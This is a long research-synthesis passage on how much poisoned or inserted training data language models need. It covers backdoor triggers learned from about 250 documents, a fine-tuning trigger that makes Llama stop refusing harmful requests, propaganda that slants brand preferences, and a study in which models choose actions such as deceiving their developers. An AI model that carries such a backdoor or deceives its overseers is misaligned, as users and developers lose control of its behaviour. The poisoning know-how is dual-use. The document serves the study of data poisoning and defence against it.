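Models of every size reliably learned the behavior from 250 documents, but none did from 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. By then, the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

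The learning curves are more informative than these final results, because they show how many of the documents a model had seen when the behavior appeared. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the curves in its own summary:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Inserted documents seen when the behavior appears |
|---|---|---|
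| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | about 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | about 100 to 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | from about 100 to 125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | from about 100 to 125 |

The runs with 100 documents probably failed because they ran out of documents just before the behavior would have appeared. The table is also strong evidence against token share as the measure of exposure. In the standard run with 250 documents, the smallest model began to respond about three quarters of the way through, after about 190 documents. The largest model would have needed about 4,100 documents to reach the same share, but it began to respond after fewer than 150.

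The number of documents needed is only "near-constant", though. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the behavior last and most weakly, even though the documents made up the largest share of its training text. That number is barely enough for the smallest model, though comfortably enough for the larger ones.

### The same model with more or less text

The runs with half and double the data test whether larger models' greater efficiency was hiding an effect of dilution. At both smaller model sizes, the behavior appeared after about the same number of documents in the short, standard and long runs. For the 600-million-parameter model, the documents' share of the training data varied eightfold across these runs, from 250 documents in 24 billion tokens to 500 documents in 6 billion.

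The curves are noisy enough to allow some dilution. If the shortest runs needed 150 documents and the longest needed 250, the two ends of the range, then four times the text would require 1.7 times the documents. The same trend would roughly triple the number needed when going from 12 to 260 billion tokens. Model size could therefore be masking a threefold effect, but not the 22-fold effect predicted from token share.

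A second set of experiments tested a different behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues started with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its original training and trained it for 300 more steps. Examples of this switch made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, or roughly 300 to 15,000 examples. Models trained on the same number of examples switched language about equally often, regardless of the examples' share of the data. But 300 steps cover only about 630 million tokens, so these runs can't show what happens when billions of tokens of other text separate the examples.

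The researchers also varied how much clean text came before the examples. They started from Pythia checkpoints that had trained on about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens, and trained each at the same learning rate on several batches containing only relevant examples. After about four batches, all three had learned the behavior well. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model late in training gains as much from a new passage as one early in training.

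Fine-tuning gave similar results over a hundredfold range of data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger. They then searched for a simple formula that fits the success rates:

success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number with the trigger. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 triggered examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so in practice it barely increases as the set gets larger.

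The exact equation deserves little trust. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit equally well and that small changes in the data can favor a different one. A similar formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained to switch to German, predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. The measurements still support the main point, because that range was the same for all three sizes of training set.

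Other settings changed the number more than clean data did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Order also mattered in Llama, where twenty triggered examples at the start of fine-tuning still had some effect at the end, but twenty placed after all the clean examples had none. With fewer clean examples beforehand, fewer triggered examples were needed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and it is an exception to their rule, since the amount of clean data does change the number needed here.

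### Counting gradient steps

A larger exception appears when many relevant examples share a batch. In some of the Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a 1,024-example batch with relevant examples, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of these batches made little difference to the number of relevant examples the model needed. When the batches contained a higher share of relevant examples, the model needed more of them in total, though slightly fewer steps. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on the behavior, so extra examples within a step are partly wasted.

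A plausible reason is that the gradients for all the examples in a batch are computed before the model is updated. If the examples teach the same simple thing, their gradients point in much the same direction, and the five-hundredth adds little to the first hundred. The gradient for an example in a later batch is computed on the updated model, so it can reflect what the model has not yet learned.

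The 72 main runs can't separate documents from steps, because inserted documents rarely shared a batch. If a fraction *π* of the examples shows the behavior and a batch holds *B* examples drawn at random, the chance that a batch contains at least one, as given in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026), is

1 − (1 − *π*)^*B*

Multiplying this by the number of steps gives the expected number of steps that contain the behavior. With batches the size of Hubble's, a 12-billion-token run has about 5,700 steps, and 250 documents would fall into about 245 different ones. In a 260-billion-token run, almost every document would fall into a different step. Counting documents and counting steps therefore give nearly the same dose.

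The number of triggered examples can differ from the number of steps containing them in the Llama fine-tuning runs, which used batches of 32. Thirty triggered examples in a set of 1,000 would fall into about 19 different steps, since the whole run has only 31. In a set of 100,000, they would fall into 30. The fitted formula gives the smaller set 80% success and the larger one 76%, whereas the smaller set should do clearly worse if only steps mattered. At this modest density, the number of examples is therefore the better predictor. This is weak evidence, however, because the longer run also has many more unrelated steps that could undo some of the learning.

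The behavior's influence also varies among the training steps that contain it. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how models extend what they learn about invented categories, kept the number of inserted sequences per batch fixed while raising the batch size from 32 to 1,024. The main pattern of results held, but *Latent Taxonomies* warns against comparing effect sizes across the two settings, because the inserted text made up only about 0.1% of the larger batches and so had less influence on each step.

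*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller batches slightly reduced verbatim memorization in models trained on 83 billion tokens with batches of between 0.5 and 2 million tokens. This happened even though every passage appeared equally often and made up a larger share of its batch. The extra unrelated updates between exposures may have outweighed the stronger effect of each exposure, which would fit the faster forgetting that Chang and colleagues saw with small batches.

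Clarke and colleagues also found a minimum number at the other extreme of density. In their German experiment, the model needed about 500 relevant examples among 100,000 clean ones. However, adding more clean data weakened the behavior once a batch held fewer than one relevant example on average. Around that point, more clean data can no longer spread the examples over many more steps and mostly adds unrelated steps between them. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were much sparser than that and still worked, so whether sparseness matters must depend on the behavior or the kind of training.

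### What counts as a document

Souly and colleagues use the word "sample" for three things. In the 72 main runs, a sample is a document averaging 1,680 tokens. In the Pythia runs, it is a training window of 2,048 tokens, of which about 300 show the behavior. In fine-tuning, it is a single question with its answer. The number of samples needed ranges from a few dozen question-answer pairs to the roughly 4,000 windows in four full Pythia batches. The number is therefore close to constant only across different amounts of other data, and a count from one setting can't simply be applied to another.

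Even within pretraining, the model receives fixed-length windows rather than whole documents, and the software usually cuts the text without regard to where a document begins. With windows of 2,048 tokens, a document of 1,680 tokens has about an 82% chance of being cut in two. The 250 documents would then become roughly 455 pieces, many of which might land in different batches. The model can't learn to connect the trigger with the unusual response from a piece that contains only the response. With windows of 8,192 tokens, the chance of a cut falls to about 20%. Two developers who train on the same 250 documents can therefore give their models noticeably different amounts of exposure.

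Position within the window can matter as well. Xu and colleagues trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on windows of 8,192 tokens. The training data included groups of 500 book passages, each of which filled a window and appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage. After 128 appearances, the largest model continued 248 of 500 passages for 8,000 tokens without an error, compared with 46 of 500 after 32 appearances.

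Xu and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from a little further into the passage, even when the prompt was much longer. The models seem to rely on the opening tokens of a window to retrieve the rest. Moving a passage deeper into its window during training also made it much harder to extract, even with the same number of appearances. These results are for word-for-word recall, and a triggered behavior may depend less on position. For memorization, at least, a count of documents leaves out an important factor, the passage's position in its training window.

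Documents also vary in length. Anthropic points out that anyone who could get a single page into a training corpus could make the page bigger. A page as long as the 250 documents together would have 420,000 tokens and fill about 205 windows of 2,048 tokens, yet a search of the corpus would list it as one document. Whether it would teach a model as much as 250 separate documents depends on how the software shuffles the windows. If the windows all landed in the same few batches, the Pythia results suggest that they would have less effect. A report of a document count should therefore include the average document length, the window length and the number of batches that contain the behavior.

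### Harder behaviors, longer runs and later training

Both pretraining behaviors were simple responses to a fixed phrase, so we shouldn't expect 250 documents to be enough for every behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model in which about 50,000 documents, or 0.01% of the corpus, had almost no effect for one more complex behavior. After later training, the behavior appeared on only 0.8% of prompts. This measurement came after the later training, so it doesn't show whether the model learned little or lost most of what it had learned.

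Harder behaviors also take more data to learn in harmless tasks. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, models with few training examples used crude shortcuts and never learned to make the comparison itself.

No one can yet calculate in advance how much data is needed to teach a model a new behavior. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) call for a standard unit for the amount of such data and a measure of how difficult a behavior is to teach. Without both, they argue, the claim that harder behaviors need more data can't be tested properly. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the same researchers found that when the aim was to teach a broad preference, success depended on the share of such documents in the training data rather than their number. This is possibly because ordinary text works against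 a general change in behavior but not against a response to a rare phrase. Share also predicts general damage to a model's performance on clean text, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*.

The number of documents might also not stay constant in much longer runs. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were on average about a billion tokens apart. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, they would be 60 billion apart. Chang and colleagues' uncertain estimate is that the gains from repeated passages no longer add up when the passages are more than 105 billion tokens apart, which 250 documents would reach in a run of about 26 trillion tokens. That estimate is for invented facts rather than triggered behaviors, but it shows how a count could look constant over the tested range and still change beyond it.

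Researchers have so far learned little about retention from the number of documents. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a Pythia model on clean text, the German response faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as facts did in Chang and colleagues' experiments. One training mixture lost the behavior faster than another at first but had kept more of it after 3,000 steps.

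Fine-tuning Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated the triggered switch to German. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the switch to below 30% in models that had learned it from 90 or 180 examples. Developers who don't know what a model has learned can't choose such well-matched examples, so these results probably overstate how much of the behavior ordinary post-training would remove.

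## Share of training tokens, and why it can disagree with the count

Models learn memorized passages, test questions and invented biographies less well when these make up a smaller share of the training text, and sometimes don't learn them at all. Adding unrelated text to a training run can therefore weaken what a model learns from the same number of documents. For the triggered behaviors in the previous section, the number of documents is almost all that matters, so adding unrelated text has little effect.

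### The same copies in more text

In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same number of copies of each text in both. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one, so the surrounding text differs only in amount. In the 8-billion-parameter model, memorization rose with the number of copies in both runs, but more slowly in the longer run on nearly every test.

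Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, which goes a little further than the evidence. If token share were exactly the right unit, 16 copies in the short run would have the same effect as 80 in the long one. But the curve for the long run would also lie below the curve for the short run if dilution mattered only slightly and 16 copies matched, say, 25. Hubble therefore refutes the view that only the count matters, without establishing that token share is the right unit.

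Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven standard benchmarks into the training data of small models, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions. Twelve copies of each question raised the accuracy of a 124-million-parameter model by 18 percentage points when it trained on about 5 billion tokens, but made no measurable difference when it trained on about 37 billion.

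Model size had the opposite effect. With the text fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion parameters.

The decline with more text comes from forgetting. In another run of the small model, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. After a further 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When the researchers instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens after the insertion, the model kept part of its advantage on the questions it had seen. A share of all tokens processed can therefore overstate the dilution in a run that makes many passes over a small corpus.

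### A threshold in the mixing ratio

Gu and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a set of facts can rise abruptly, rather than gradually, as their share of the training tokens increases. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens of each mix. They then prompted it with the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checked whether it completed the fact exactly. The model got almost nothing right when biographies made up 10 to 25% of the mix, but accuracy began to climb above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on mixes containing 1.28 million biographies learned almost nothing at shares up to 30%, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

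Gu and colleagues tested whether the models with low shares just needed more exposures. They extended the runs at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens for the smaller model, or about 3,000 exposures per biography, and to 128 billion for the larger, or about 200. Accuracy stayed near zero for both models. The smaller model was more accurate after about 400 exposures at a 40% share than after 3,000 at a 20% share.

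The count works at shares above 40%, where the number of steps the small model needed to reach a given accuracy was proportional to 1 divided by the share. Halving the share doubled the training time, so the model needed the same number of exposures either way. Below 40%, training time rose much faster as the share fell. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares. The right unit can therefore change even when the model, data and test stay the same.

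The effect also appears when a model learns a procedure rather than facts. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. The coordinates were new each time, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing answers. It learned almost nothing until the examples passed a critical share.

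Some apparent thresholds may only reflect short training runs. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* proposes a critical density for learning to compare countries, between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data. At 0.1%, the correct procedure emerged at around step 2,500. If the model needed a fixed number of examples, then at 0.01% the procedure would emerge at around step 25,000, and training may have ended before then. The long runs at a 20% share are better evidence because they raised the count 16-fold while keeping the share fixed.

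### Why a model with room to spare ignores a source

The small model had enough capacity to store the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated 47.6 bits per person for a similar set of facts, so 320,000 biographies would take about 15 million bits. They also estimated that a model can store 2 bits per parameter, which gives a model with 70 million parameters a capacity of 140 million bits.

Gu and colleagues argue that the model has better uses for the space. Their theory has four steps:

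1. Treat a fully trained model as a store of *M* bits, filled in whatever way lowers the average loss the most. A hiker with a small knapsack does the same by packing the items with the highest value per kilogram.
2. Each bit stored about a fact saves one bit of loss whenever that fact comes up. If biographies have share *s*, and a given fact comes up with probability *p* within them, the average saving is *s* · *p*. All the facts are equally frequent, so the last bit saves as much as the first.
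3. Web text is different, because its most common patterns save a lot and its rare ones very little. Experiments suggest that the loss on web text falls as a constant plus *A* · *M*^−α. One more bit of capacity then saves (1 − *s*) · *A* · α · *M*^−(α+1), which shrinks as *M* grows.
4. The model spends capacity on web text for as long as the next bit saves more there. If the capacity runs out before the saving on web text has dropped to *s* · *p*, the biographies get nothing.

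Setting the two savings equal gives the threshold. For small shares, it is

threshold share ≈ constant / (*p* · *M*^(α+1))

The change is sudden because every bit of biographical information is equally valuable to store, so once one bit is worth storing, all of them are.

The theory also implies that learning depends on the share of each fact, *s* · *p*, rather than the share of the whole source. Gu and colleagues tested this by discarding biographies. When the 410-million-parameter model trained on a random 56% of its biographies, it completed about 40% of all the facts, counting those about the discarded people in the total. With 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy fell back to near zero. Discarding biographies raises both the count and the share of each remaining one, so this experiment confirms the threshold but can't distinguish the effect of count from that of share.

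Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so by the formula, the threshold frequency should be inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.283. To measure the exponent directly, they sorted 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequency and looked for the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80% in models of different sizes. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 times rarer. Three families of published models showed a similar pattern on facts from Wikipedia, with page views used as a proxy for frequency, but the exponent differed between families.

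*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the same capacity-allocation idea to mixtures of several sources. It assumes that sources share basic knowledge but differ in rare, specialized knowledge, and it predicts that changing the mix mainly affects how well the model learns the specialized part. If so, a source competes with the rest of the corpus mostly for the capacity left over after the model learns the basics.

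### Losing ground between exposures

The knapsack theory describes the result of training but not how training reaches it. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) offers a rival explanation of the threshold, based on rates. Relevant examples in a batch strengthen a developing ability, while the other examples weaken it. The gains are tiny at first because a half-formed ability hardly improves any prediction. If too little of each batch is relevant, the other examples weaken the ability more than the relevant ones strengthen it at every stage, and it never forms however long training continues.

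Dong tested this by training small Pythia models to copy repeated passages. When such passages made up 20% of each batch, the models never learned to copy them, even when batches were eight times as large and so contained eight times as many relevant tokens. At 35% and above, they always learned. The threshold disappeared when the rest of the text was meaningless filler or very easy to learn. The critical share depends on how strongly the remaining text competes, so a share measured in one corpus may not apply in another. This result doesn't decide between the two theories, since text that is easy to learn also takes up little capacity.

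The two explanations may describe the same process. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks with very different frequencies. The narrow networks failed on the rare tasks, and training them up to ten times longer didn't lower the loss. They then withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and made up for it with a concentrated batch, so that the task's overall share stayed the same. A narrow network learned a little from each concentrated batch and lost it before the next one, while a wide network kept most of what it learned and improved each time.

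Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequent tasks. A wide network has enough capacity to learn these well, after which they produce only small gradients and stop overwriting the rare ones. In a narrow network, the frequent tasks never finish improving, so their gradients keep overwriting the rare tasks, and the network forgets those faster. Among language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned new tasks that were both rare and complex, and gradients from different tasks interfered less with one another in these models.

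### From "250 documents at every size" to "share doesn't matter"

The experiments by Souly and colleagues seem to contradict all this. The argument that share is irrelevant goes roughly as follows:

1. Models of every tested size learned the triggered behavior from 250 documents.
2. The documents' share of the training text was 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.
3. Nothing else that differed between the runs made up for the smaller share.
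4. The test would have shown a difference if there had been one.
5. Other behaviors and longer runs would give the same result.

The first two statements are simply what happened. The others are open to doubt.

The larger models' greater efficiency could have made up for the smaller share of training tokens. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) looked for the smallest dose of exposure a model needs to reach 90% of the accuracy of a reference model trained on the target data first. In toy language models, larger models needed a smaller dose.

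Bordt and colleagues measured what happens when model and text grow together, at the same 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of each inserted question fell 13-fold. The table gives the models' accuracy:

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
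| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies raised accuracy by 6 points in the smallest model and by 16 in the two largest, even though the copies made up a smaller share of the larger models' training tokens. But with the same kind of data, 12 copies stopped having any effect on the smallest model once it trained on enough other text. An experiment that increases model size and the amount of training text together can therefore miss a strong effect of dilution.

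The speed at which models forget may explain this. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions partway through the training of two OLMo models, one with 5.9 times as many parameters as the other. The larger model took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the questions. If forgetting time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and developers lengthen training in the same proportion, then the effect of an average exposure will have faded by the same fraction when training ends, whatever the model's size. The count would then predict the result perfectly across model sizes, even though share matters a great deal for any one model.

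Souly and colleagues found little dilution when they varied the amount of training text and kept model size fixed, but they tested only a fourfold range on two small models. *SilentCall* (2026) varied both the number of examples and their share across 161 runs, and also found that the number mattered and the share did not. But these were short fine-tuning runs, with little time between exposures.

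The test may also have concealed differences between the models, because with 250 documents every model ended far above the threshold that Souly and colleagues set for success. In the last column of the table, for example, all four models answered about 96% of the questions correctly with 144 copies, so someone who tested only that dose would wrongly conclude that neither model size nor share matters. This objection is weaker against the learning curves of Souly and colleagues, because the behavior also appeared after a similar number of documents across models, well before the effect reached its final level.

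The behaviors also differ in how much capacity they need. Producing gibberish after a particular phrase is a single association that takes up very little, whereas 320,000 biographies need millions of bits. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were also frequent enough that the threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiments might never have applied. One pass over Gu and colleagues' 320,000 biographies is about 32 million tokens, so at a 30% share, their 70-million-parameter model saw each person about every 107 million tokens, which was just often enough for it to learn them. Souly and colleagues' smallest model had almost nine times as many parameters, and the 250 documents were only 48 million tokens apart in its training data.

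In the training data for their largest model, the documents were about a billion tokens apart. The measured exponent of 1.152 implies that a model with 13 billion parameters could tolerate gaps of about 44 billion tokens. The thresholds of the 70- and 410-million-parameter models suggest that the tolerable gap grows more slowly with model size, but even the slowest growth consistent with them gives a gap of about 2 billion tokens. These are crude extrapolations from biographies to a different kind of behavior, but they show that a threshold in share and a constant count can both be real if the documents in the second experiment were frequent enough to stay above the threshold.

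The length of training also limits the conclusion. Souly and colleagues used between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. By the figures that Bordt and colleagues cite, OLMo-7B trained on about 350 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than 200. The 124-million-parameter model lost all benefit from 12 copies at about 300 tokens per parameter. The experiments therefore support only the claim that the count, rather than the share, predicts when a model learns a simple triggered response if training is fairly short for the model's size.

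### How fading traces turn a count into a share

A small calculation, which is this reference's own illustration and not a published result, shows how both units can be right. Suppose a run of *D* tokens contains *n* evenly spaced exposures. Each leaves a trace of the same initial strength, which fades with the number *t* of tokens since the exposure as *t*^−*b*, where *b* lies between 0 and 1. The exposures are *D*/*n* tokens apart. If the last one comes one gap before the end, the traces left at the end add up to

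total = Σ (*k* · *D*/*n*)^−*b* for *k* from 1 to *n* ≈ *n* / ((1 − *b*) · *D*^*b*)

Apart from the constant 1/(1 − *b*), this is *n*/*D*^*b*. When *b* is near 0, traces hardly fade, the amount of text drops out, and the total is the count. When *b* is near 1, the total is close to *n*/*D*, which for texts of a given length is proportional to the token share. (At exactly 1, the constant gives way to a factor that grows slowly with *n*.) In between, neither unit is right. The table gives the factor by which the number of exposures must grow to keep the total the same:

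| *b* | With 5 times the text | With 22 times the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 10 |
| close to 1 | 5 | 22 |

The published experiments allow rough estimates of *b*. For Souly and colleagues' smallest model, dilution raised the number of documents needed by at most 100, from 150 in the shortest run (3.6 billion tokens) to 250 in the longest (24 billion). That increase would make *b* about 0.27, but it is an upper limit, so the true value is probably lower. For the benchmark questions, Bordt and colleagues found no effect from 12 copies in 37 billion tokens but a clear one from 4 copies in 7 billion, which requires a *b* of at least 0.66. The two models differ in size and the tests differ in sensitivity, so these differences, rather than the kind of material, may explain part of the gap.

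The exponent *b* can change as a trace ages. Chang and colleagues measured a logarithmic decay with a slope of 0.25. Over a short stretch, that decay resembles a power law, with a *b* of 0.14 when three quarters of the gain is left and 0.43 when a quarter is left. The count is therefore a better guide soon after exposure than long after it.

This change of unit matters much more if the influence of training data fades exponentially. One reason to consider such fading is that AdamW, a widely used optimizer, applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The direct contribution of an old gradient shrinks too, because each step multiplies it by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the contribution falls to 37% of its original size after about 33,000 steps, which is about 100 billion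 tokens in batches of 3 million tokens.

Bordt and colleagues tried four weight-decay settings in a small model and found that forgetting was always faster than this factor alone would imply. They estimate that by the end of training, the direct contributions from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's run had vanished, as had those from the first 10% of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3's. But early updates also influence every later one, so losing their direct contributions doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the data.

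Suppose, then, that each trace fades as *e*^(−*t*/τ), with a memory τ of 100 billion tokens, and that the last exposure comes right at the end. The total is

total = (1 − *e*^(−*D*/τ)) / (1 − *e*^(−*D*/(*n*τ)))

For 250 exposures, each worth one unit when fresh, this gives:

| Training tokens | Gap between exposures | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 40 million | 238 |
| 100 billion | 400 million | 158 |
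| 1,000 billion | 4 billion | 25.5 |
| 2,000 billion | 8 billion | 13.0 |

In a run of 10 billion tokens, almost nothing has faded, so the total is close to the count of 250. Doubling the run from 1,000 billion to 2,000 billion tokens cuts the total almost in half, as it would if share were the right unit. The total shifts from tracking the count to tracking the share when the run is about as long as the memory.

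This would reconcile most of the results above. If τ is proportional to the number of parameters and every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, then *D*/τ is the same for all models and the total depends only on *n*. Varying the amount of training text for a single model changes *D*/τ, so dilution appears, as in Hubble. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to the success rate in their Pythia runs has no term for the amount of data, as one would expect from runs too short for much to fade.

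Exponential fading also produces a threshold. At a fixed share, the gap *g* between exposures is fixed, and the total levels off at about τ/*g* however long training continues. If a model needs a total of *S* to learn something, the required training is roughly

*D* ≈ −τ · ln(1 − *S* · *g*/τ)

At high shares, *g* is small and the required training comes to *S* · *g* tokens, or *S* exposures whatever the share. As *g* approaches τ/*S*, the required training grows without limit. Gu and colleagues measured a curve of this general shape, with a count that is constant at high shares and rises steeply at low ones. The match is only qualitative. A power law with *b* below 1 would not produce this shape, because the total would keep growing with longer training at any share.

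The calculation assumes that every exposure has the same initial strength, but the learning rate changes during training and a model learns less from a sentence it already predicts well. It also assumes that τ is fixed, but experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that the speed of forgetting depends on how much of the model's capacity is still needed for the other text. It leaves out any help from related text, and it can't be used to predict how large a total a given behavior requires.

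Adding up the traces also assumes that they fade independently. If they did, exposures bunched at the end of training would always leave the largest total. But Bordt and colleagues found that their models did best on questions whose copies were spread evenly over the whole run, better even than on those whose copies happened to fall late. In Hubble, by contrast, texts confined to the last quarter of training left a stronger memory than texts spread over the whole run.

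## Broad traits and the data around them

A trait is a broad disposition, such as a persona or a preference, that a model shows on prompts unlike its training examples. A model can pick up a trait that no training document states. Researchers can count exposures to a password or a birthday by searching the corpus for it, but to count exposures to a trait, they first have to decide which texts bear on it. They decide this in very different ways, and their results depend heavily on the choice.

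### Slanted comments about two companies

The simplest case is a preference that many texts support for different reasons. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* uses three pairs of competitors, such as Citroën and Renault. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions whose answers all favored the same company, on grounds such as comfort, cost or reliability. They mixed 40 of these into pretraining text and kept 20 for testing. They then measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favoring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

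*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* defines the dose as a share of pretraining tokens. In a model with 65 million parameters, shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% shifted the preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points compared with a clean model. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share means 20 times as many slanted tokens in the largest model as in the smallest. The table sorts some of the results by the number of slanted tokens instead:

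| Parameters | Share | Slanted tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
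| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shift after pretraining follows the number of slanted tokens much better than their share of the training data. At a share of 0.001%, the shift ranges from 3.0 to 11.2 points, while two models of very different size that trained on about 270,000 slanted tokens shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The fit isn't perfect, since a 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after 600,000 slanted tokens. The larger models also trained for longer, so their greater efficiency could be hiding an effect of dilution, as it could for triggered behaviors.

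The number of distinct texts can't explain any of these differences, because it was 40 in every run. Each text was roughly 50 tokens long, so the models saw each one between about 13 and 26,000 times. The shift levels off near 20 points, perhaps because 40 arguments can teach a model only a limited amount about a new one.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions removed most of the preference, and more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest 14%. In the largest model, a hundredfold difference in dose had no clear effect on the preference left after fine-tuning. Bordt and colleagues found the opposite for benchmark questions, which larger models forgot more slowly. The larger models here may have lost more of the preference because they learned more from the fine-tuning data, which was the same for all models.

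### Text about how AI systems behave

It is less clear which texts to count for broader traits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves worse because its training data is full of stories and articles about badly behaved AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In some runs, about 1% of the tokens came from invented articles, lectures and stories in which an AI behaves well or badly in a high-stakes situation. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the bad one, such as deceiving its developers. The added texts covered the situations in only some of the test questions.

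| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| 1% added about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| Existing text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |

The texts about good behavior lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 points, while the same amount of text about bad behavior raised it by only 6. Filtering affected 9.3% of the pretraining data, many times more text than the researchers added, but lowered the rate by only 14 points. The filter was a list of words, so it presumably caught a lot of text with little bearing on how an AI should act. Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the models at 45% and 51% may have had no firm disposition, which would leave much more room for improvement than for harm. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the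 6-point difference is weak evidence.

Later training reversed one effect. After the same fine-tuning on example answers and preferences, the model trained on extra text about bad behavior made fewer bad choices than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer notion of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. The positive texts still helped after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text.

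The researchers also tried adding 500 million tokens of positive text at the very end, mixed half and half with ordinary text. After fine-tuning, this model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had trained on eleven times as many positive tokens, spread over the whole run. The late positive text made up 0.09% of all the tokens but 50% of the tokens in its stage, so its "share" differs by a factor of more than 500 depending on which total is used.

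In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of exposure the same and changed only its timing. They used a language model to write short first-person comments on 51 million training documents, judging each document's content by a written set of principles. About 10% of all documents received comments, but the comments added only 0.55% to the tokens. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout its 500-billion-token run, and another trained on the same comments only in the final stage.

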